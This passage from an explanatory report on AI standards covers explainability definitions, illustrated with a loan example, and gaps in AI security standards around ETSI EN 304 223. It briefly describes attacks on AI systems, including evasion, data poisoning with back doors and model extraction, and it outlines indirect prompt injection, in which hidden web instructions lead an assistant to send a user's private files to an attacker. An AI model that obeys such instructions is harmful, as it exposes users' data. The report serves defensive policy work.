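There is no public evidence that the workshop changed either text, though a few similarities suggest it may have. The final TS 6254 counts some analysis and visualisation methods as part of explainability, as the workshop had done for interpretability, and the word "interpretability" was added to its title at a late stage. But the participants were editing existing drafts, so the shared ideas may have come from the committee. The committee also received comments from other sources. A status presentation by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, from 2024 or later, shows that the committee was still working through comments on ISO/IEC 12792. Only the committee's record of which comments it accepted, and why, could settle the question.

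### One loan application under different definitions

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications, and the system rejects a woman's application. The bank has published a manual describing how the system treats different kinds of application, but nobody tells her why it rejected hers.

IEEE 7001 covers loan recommendation systems. If the level for robots also applies to these systems, the manual is enough for level 1 for users, and the bank can call the system compliant. But the system is not explainable to her under the definition in TS 6254, because she can't comprehend the reasons for its decision. The bank can't fail TS 6254, because it only gives guidance, but the bank could still breach a contract or a regulator's rule that uses its definition.

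The bank then adds a tool that attributes the refusal to her high debts. Her debts would have been enough to justify a refusal, but the model relied on her postcode. TS 6254 accepts two kinds of reason in an explanation. A "rationale" identifies what affected the decision, while a "justification" only has to be sufficient for it, even if it played no part. The tool's output could therefore count as an explanation. It would probably fail IEEE 7001's definition of transparency, which calls for honest information relevant to the causes, and the workshop's requirement that a system "correctly" produce its reasons.

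This second conflict matters more to the applicant, because she might pay off her debts, apply again and still be refused. A regulator investigating discrimination would also need to know about the postcode, which can be closely linked to ethnicity.

### Two outside studies

Nannini and colleagues found similar confusion in government policy. They collected strategies, reports, laws and standards published since 2018 in the EU, the US and the UK, identified common themes, and compared them with academic research on explainability. Many documents called for explanations without specifying what kind, for whom or for what purpose. The term "end-users", for example, could mean people who use an AI system or people who use its explanations. Two IEEE groups were separately preparing a guide and a standard on explainable AI, which the researchers saw as a sign of poor coordination.

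The study also shows that better definitions would not be enough. Explanation methods often misrepresent the model, give inconsistent results or fail when someone tampers with the input. People can misread a sound explanation or trust a bad one because it confirms what they already believe. Vague rules let providers choose whichever explanation is easiest or most flattering. In the UK, the study found useful guidance for industry, including *Explaining Decisions with AI*, which the Turing and the ICO produced in 2020, but little attention to the rights of end users.

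This is only a partly independent check on the Hub's work, since Smith was involved in both. The study also predates the final AI Act and both ISO/IEC documents, and the authors do not say whether two people classified each document independently.

Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues used a more systematic method in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*. They compared seven documents relevant to Europe, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 22989 and IEEE 7000, a standard on ethical design separate from IEEE 7001. They assessed each document against 24 criteria, such as whether it links transparency to training data or names auditors as an audience, marking each criterion "yes", "no" or "unclear". At least two authors examined each document, and at least five helped resolve any disagreement.

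No two of the seven documents had fully compatible conceptions of transparency, and three gave no clear definition. All seven treated transparency as dependent on the audience, but only four explicitly named testing or auditing organisations, and only two clearly addressed regulators. All except ISO/IEC 22989 explicitly named people who are affected by a system but don't use it. The study's example is job candidates whose applications a recruiter screens with AI. A loan applicant is in much the same position, but TS 6254 describes a loan applicant as an end user. A duty to inform "users" might therefore cover loan applicants, or only the bank's staff.

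These results are stronger evidence than the workshop's that the definitions differ. However, the sample is small, and the authors chose it through their work on Germany's standardisation roadmap. They had not yet assessed ISO/IEC 12792, which does include sections on consumers and workers. Some of the variation also comes from the documents' different purposes.

Different definitions need not contradict one another, and a bank could often satisfy several by meeting the strictest, at some extra cost. That becomes harder when the way a model reached its decision is too complicated for an applicant to follow. The workshop's definition of transparency calls for information that is both "faithful" and "understandable", but an explanation simple enough for the applicant to understand may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

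## What gaps were found in standards for AI security and safety?

Researchers at CETaS, the Turing's security research centre, concluded in March 2024 that standards for protecting AI systems from attack were at an early stage. Updated cybersecurity standards could deal with many of the problems, but supply chains and generative AI raised new ones. A European standard has since narrowed some of these gaps. Experts still disagree about how much detail formal standards bodies should try to write for the most advanced models.

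### Safety, security and resilience

A safe system does not harm people. A secure system withstands people who try to steal from it, manipulate it or disable it. A resilient system keeps working when something goes wrong, or recovers quickly. If a self-driving car misreads a faded stop sign, it has a safety problem even though nobody attacked it. If someone puts stickers on the sign to fool the car, it also has a security problem. A resilient car might detect that something is wrong and pull over.

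In *Safety, security and resilience in trustworthy AI*, a post on the Hub's website, BSI's Tim McGarr discussed the three properties together, without defining each one or saying which standards apply to which. He named only two standards. ISO/IEC 42001, then still a draft, was one of a group of AI standards that were "only starting" to address the area. ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, already covered much of it, but he expected AI to need its own version. He also called for research, metrics and risk assessment, because standards alone would not make AI trustworthy.

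### How attacks on AI differ from other cyberattacks

Like other software, AI systems are vulnerable to stolen passwords and unpatched servers, but they also have weaknesses of their own. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (March 2023), ENISA grouped examples of these weaknesses by the three traditional goals of security.

| Goal | Attack | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Oracle attack | The attacker sends carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs to copy the model or learn about its training data |
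| Confidentiality | Model disclosure | The model's internal values leak through human error or a poorly secured supplier |
| Integrity | Evasion | Small changes to an input cause a large error, as with the stickers on the stop sign |
| Integrity | Poisoning | The attacker alters the training data or the model, perhaps to insert a back door |
| Availability | Denial of service | The attacker designs an input that takes the model a very long time to process |

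Machine learning also makes attacks harder to recognise. A model makes some mistakes even when nobody interferes with it, its workings are often opaque, and it has too many possible inputs to test them all. Engineers who see the car ignore a stop sign may not know whether the cause was an ordinary error or an attack. Reliable measurements would help, because a sudden rise in a model's error rate can indicate an attack. ENISA notes that this is better at detecting large-scale attacks than a single targeted one.

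Systems that keep learning from the data they receive in use are especially easy to poison, because the quality of that data is very hard to check in real time. ENISA wrote that the necessary safeguards, such as continuous validation and monitoring, were possible in principle but still being researched.

### What existing standards cover and what they miss

Rosamund Powell, Sam Stockwell, Nalanda Sharadjaya and Hugh Boyes wrote *Towards Secure AI* to help policymakers judge how far international standards could meet these threats. According to the abstract, many of the challenges are not new, and SDOs can resolve them by updating cybersecurity standards. CETaS identified two areas where new problems were developing quickly: AI supply chain security and threats that emerged with generative AI.

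ENISA had reached a similar view a year earlier, using poisoning as an example. Quality assurance standards for software already include measures against "data manipulation", but without stating that this includes poisoning, so an engineer looking for protection against poisoning could overlook them. The standards could be updated with a short guidance document, or a few added sentences, explaining that these measures apply to poisoning.

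Other gaps would take more than a few sentences to fill. ISO/IEC 27001, like ISO/IEC 42001, applies to organisations, but the right defences depend on the particular system.

Supply chains are a problem because developers often build on other companies' models, open-source components and data from many sources. ENISA found that standards left the traceability of data and components throughout their life "largely unaddressed", and that this affected most of the threats it considered. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives this finding some support. It audited three AI frameworks line by line and recorded 136 security concerns, and third-party components were a particular difficulty. However, none of the three was a consensus standard, so the audit shows a weakness in the guidance that companies use but provides little evidence about the work of ISO or ETSI.

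ENISA's list of gaps, published about four months after ChatGPT's release, has no separate entry for generative AI. A typical threat to generative AI systems is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document. An AI assistant that reads the text may follow those instructions, for instance by sending a user's private files to the attacker.

ENISA also found that SDOs lacked a shared understanding of basic terms, that metrics for properties such as robustness were incomplete, and that no standards covered the skills and tools of the people who assess AI systems. The last gap could undermine efforts to fix the others, since a good security requirement offers little assurance if the assessor cannot tell whether a system meets it.

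CETaS made three main recommendations:

- governments should do more to support SDOs;
- the people who have to apply crucial standards should be able to obtain and use them;
- funders should invest in research on attacks against AI, so that future standards offer "robust and specific mitigation strategies" and do not merely identify vulnerabilities.

ENISA's findings support the case for research. In 2023, scientists were still working out how to measure resistance to evasion and how to deal with poisoning, and their results were often not comparable. A committee could write a first standard on these subjects but would probably have to revise it regularly.

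Poor access to standards also limited ENISA's own study. ENISA found it "almost impossible" to see the contents of many documents, especially drafts, and could judge those only by their titles. It focused mainly on ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI, whose standards the EU could adopt to support its laws. Some of the gaps it found may therefore have been smaller than they appeared.

### Who is missing from the committees

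On 24 September 2024 the Hub held a webinar on what the CETaS findings meant for wider participation. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Towards secure AI for all* (2024), the panel would consider who suffers when attackers exploit an AI system, and whether standards are a suitable way to protect those people. The Hub named civil society among the underrepresented groups. The speakers were Issy Hall of DSIT, Chiara Giovannini of the European consumer body ANEC, and Kris Shrishak, a public interest technologist at Enforce. The event page does not record their conclusions.

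*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 study by Roberts and Ziosi, draws on interviews with 50 experts, who identified civil society organisations, small and medium-sized companies, and participants from the Global South as underrepresented in AI standard-setting. The main obstacles were a lack of money and time. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies have well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five hours.

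Some interviewees said that multinational companies place experts on several national committees and so influence several votes in ISO and IEC. But interviewees described OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI as largely absent.

Wider participation can also slow a committee's work, because people who attend irregularly sometimes reopen questions that it had almost settled. Consultations such as the Hub's 2023 workshop on transparency take less of participants' time, but some civil society representatives doubted that they would have real influence without full membership.

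### What ETSI EN 304 223 changed

ETSI's standard EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) dates the standard's publication to 15 January 2026, while techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* dates its release to December 2025. The standard contains 13 principles across five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The end-of-life phase matters because a discarded model may still contain traces of confidential training data.

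The standard began with guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, CISA, published in November 2023. The UK government used them to draft a code of practice and consulted on it in 2024. According to the government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, 80% of respondents supported its approach. After publishing the code in early 2025, the government took it to ETSI, which turned it into a technical specification. National standards bodies then commented and voted on a version that became the European standard. The Hub hosted an online consultation on the draft on 6 November 2025, according to Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*.

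There is no evidence that *Towards Secure AI* led to the standard. The NCSC guidelines came out four months before the CETaS report, and Hall's account does not mention the report, though she had spoken at the Hub's webinar on it and so knew of its findings. There may also be a connection with ENISA, whose report lists as an author an S. Cadzow, apparently the Scott Cadzow who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI.

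| Gap | Who identified it | Position after EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Applying cybersecurity practice to AI | CETaS and ENISA | Narrowed by requirements for each phase of an AI system's life |
| Supply chains and traceability | CETaS and ENISA | Narrowed in part, with roles for developers, operators and data custodians |
| Generative AI | CETaS | Narrowed in part, with a separate ETSI report planned |
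| Access to standards | CETaS | Narrowed, since anyone can read this one on ETSI's website |
| Proven defences against new attacks | CETaS and ENISA | Open, because it depends on research |
| Metrics for robustness | ENISA | Open |
| Skills and tools of assessors | ENISA | Open |

The UK code addresses supply chains by asking developers to keep records of their training data and provide cryptographic hashes for model components, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is altered. A hospital that downloads a model can use the hash to check that nobody has tampered with it since its release. However, the hash cannot reveal whether someone poisoned the data before the developer trained the model. The hospital has to rely on the developer's records for that, or on independent testing,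 which the code also calls for.

EN 304 223 covers generative AI and explicitly addresses indirect prompt injection. ETSI's planned report on generative AI, TR 104 159, is meant to apply the principles to deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright. Several of these topics concern the harm people can do with a working system rather than attacks on the system itself.

Hall calls the requirements "clear, testable", but an assessor can confirm that a company tested its model against evasion attacks even if nobody has agreed how many the model should withstand. Hall also lists training, workshops and conformity assessment as ways to encourage adoption. Companies may need this help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity* reports that participants at a workshop on the UK code noted a gap between guidance and practice and a low awareness of AI-specific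 risks.

ETSI's standard EN 304 223 has limited legal force in the EU. Cadzow (2025), in *Polish presidency AI workshop*, says that the EU did not invite ETSI to work on the standards it requested for the AI Act. Following EN 304 223 therefore does not by itself give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act. A separate European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, *prEN 18282* (2026), was still a draft in July 2026.

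### Standards for the most advanced models

A model that is well protected from attackers can still be unsafe, because it could give dangerous advice or behave in ways its developer did not intend. The Hub devoted much of the second day of its first Global Summit, on 18 March 2025, to foundation models, which companies train on broad data and adapt to many uses.

According to the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025* (2025), answers to questions about good practice for these models were at a "nascent stage", and many kinds of organisation were working on them separately. One panel brought together the UK's AI Security Institute, IEEE, the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI, to explore whether their approaches might converge. Another session considered models with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training). People still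 disagreed about what "open" meant and lacked common terms for licences and staged releases. The programme lists questions and speakers but not conclusions, so it shows what the Hub considered unresolved rather than what the participants agreed.

Marta Ziosi opened the day's discussions with research on standards for large language models. Her paper with Roberts uses fairness as a case study. The two interviewed standards writers, users of standards and people at competing organisations, partly because committee members have an interest in their own institutions writing more standards.

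The interviewees thought the established standards bodies had strong reputations, sound procedures and broad international membership. But companies had adopted few international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 a partial exception, and many felt overwhelmed by overlapping documents from standards bodies, governments and industry groups. Technical committees also struggle with value judgements. For example, an American rule of thumb treats a selection process as possibly discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. One interviewee said a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in the UK.

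Bias is also harder to measure in language models. Researchers have several ways to measure it in a system that accepts or rejects loan applications, because they can count the decisions. A chatbot produces text for many purposes, so there is no single set of decisions to count.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that SDOs should concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, meaning established problems for which good practice is fairly stable, such as how a company manages risk or documents its tests. They say faster organisations should handle "leading-edge" issues, such as the tests themselves, and write detailed specifications to accompany the standards.

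The research also considers whether newer organisations should replace the SDOs, as happened when the Internet Engineering Task Force prevailed over ISO in setting internet standards. Companies had a strong reason to cooperate on those standards because their networks could not connect without common rules. But an AI company can sell a model without agreeing on safety rules with its competitors, so it needs outside pressure. SDOs can supply some of that pressure through certification and their ties to governments.

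The paper does not present fairness as representative of all AI standards. Fairness depends more on disputed values than many security questions do. Few people, for example, would defend a model that leaks its training data. The interviews may therefore overstate how hard it would be to agree on security requirements. The evidence on slow procedures and unequal participation applies more readily to security standards because the same institutions are involved.

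### The case for AI safety institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to study and test advanced models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that these institutes should help write standards because they combine technical staff with government authority, already cooperate internationally, and can bring together companies and researchers in their own countries. Some test models themselves, which gives them evidence about which methods work. They do not depend on selling standards, so their involvement could make the resulting standards easier to obtain.

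The policy brief compares three groups of countries that might work together, and rates each on how quickly it could respond, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much expertise it would have.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the UK, the US and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
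| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The broad membership of the ISO/IEC AI committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

These ratings are the paper's own judgements, but they show the trade-off. Like-minded governments could agree on a safety threshold fairly quickly, but countries outside the group would have little reason to accept it. The paper suggests using all three groups for different standards, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. The proposal does less for civil society, which could be as poorly represented in a network of government institutes as it is in the SDOs.

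### Are standards too slow?

An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, by which time a new generation of models may have made parts of it obsolete. Standards bodies can shorten their procedures, as CEN-CENELEC did for some of its overdue AI Act standards, but critics said that the smaller drafting groups and compressed steps weakened the principle of consensus, according to the law firm CMS. ISO and IEC can also fast-track documents that outside organisations have written. Roberts and Ziosi warn that fast-tracking is still slow compared with the pace of AI and gives companies more opportunity to shape a standard without proper scrutiny.

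The history of EN 304 223 suggests that a better answer is to publish guidance in stages. The European standard came about 26 months after the NCSC guidelines, which is no faster than a typical ISO project, but in the meantime companies could use the guidelines, then the UK code, then ETSI's technical specification. Each version had wider agreement behind it than the last.

The division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi propose is the strongest reply to the objection. Because consensus is slow, they would use it only for the rules that change least, and committees would not have to keep up with every new attack. A standard could require developers to test each new model for prompt injection, record the results and correct serious faults before release. A safety institute or MLCommons could then update the tests every few weeks while the requirement stayed the same.

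A testing requirement works only if someone decides which tests count, because otherwise a developer could meet it with an old or easy test. To decide this, the standards committees need to cooperate closely with the organisations that design the tests. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI had formal links with the ISO/IEC AI committee in 2025, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the safety institutes' relationships with standards development organisations appeared weak.
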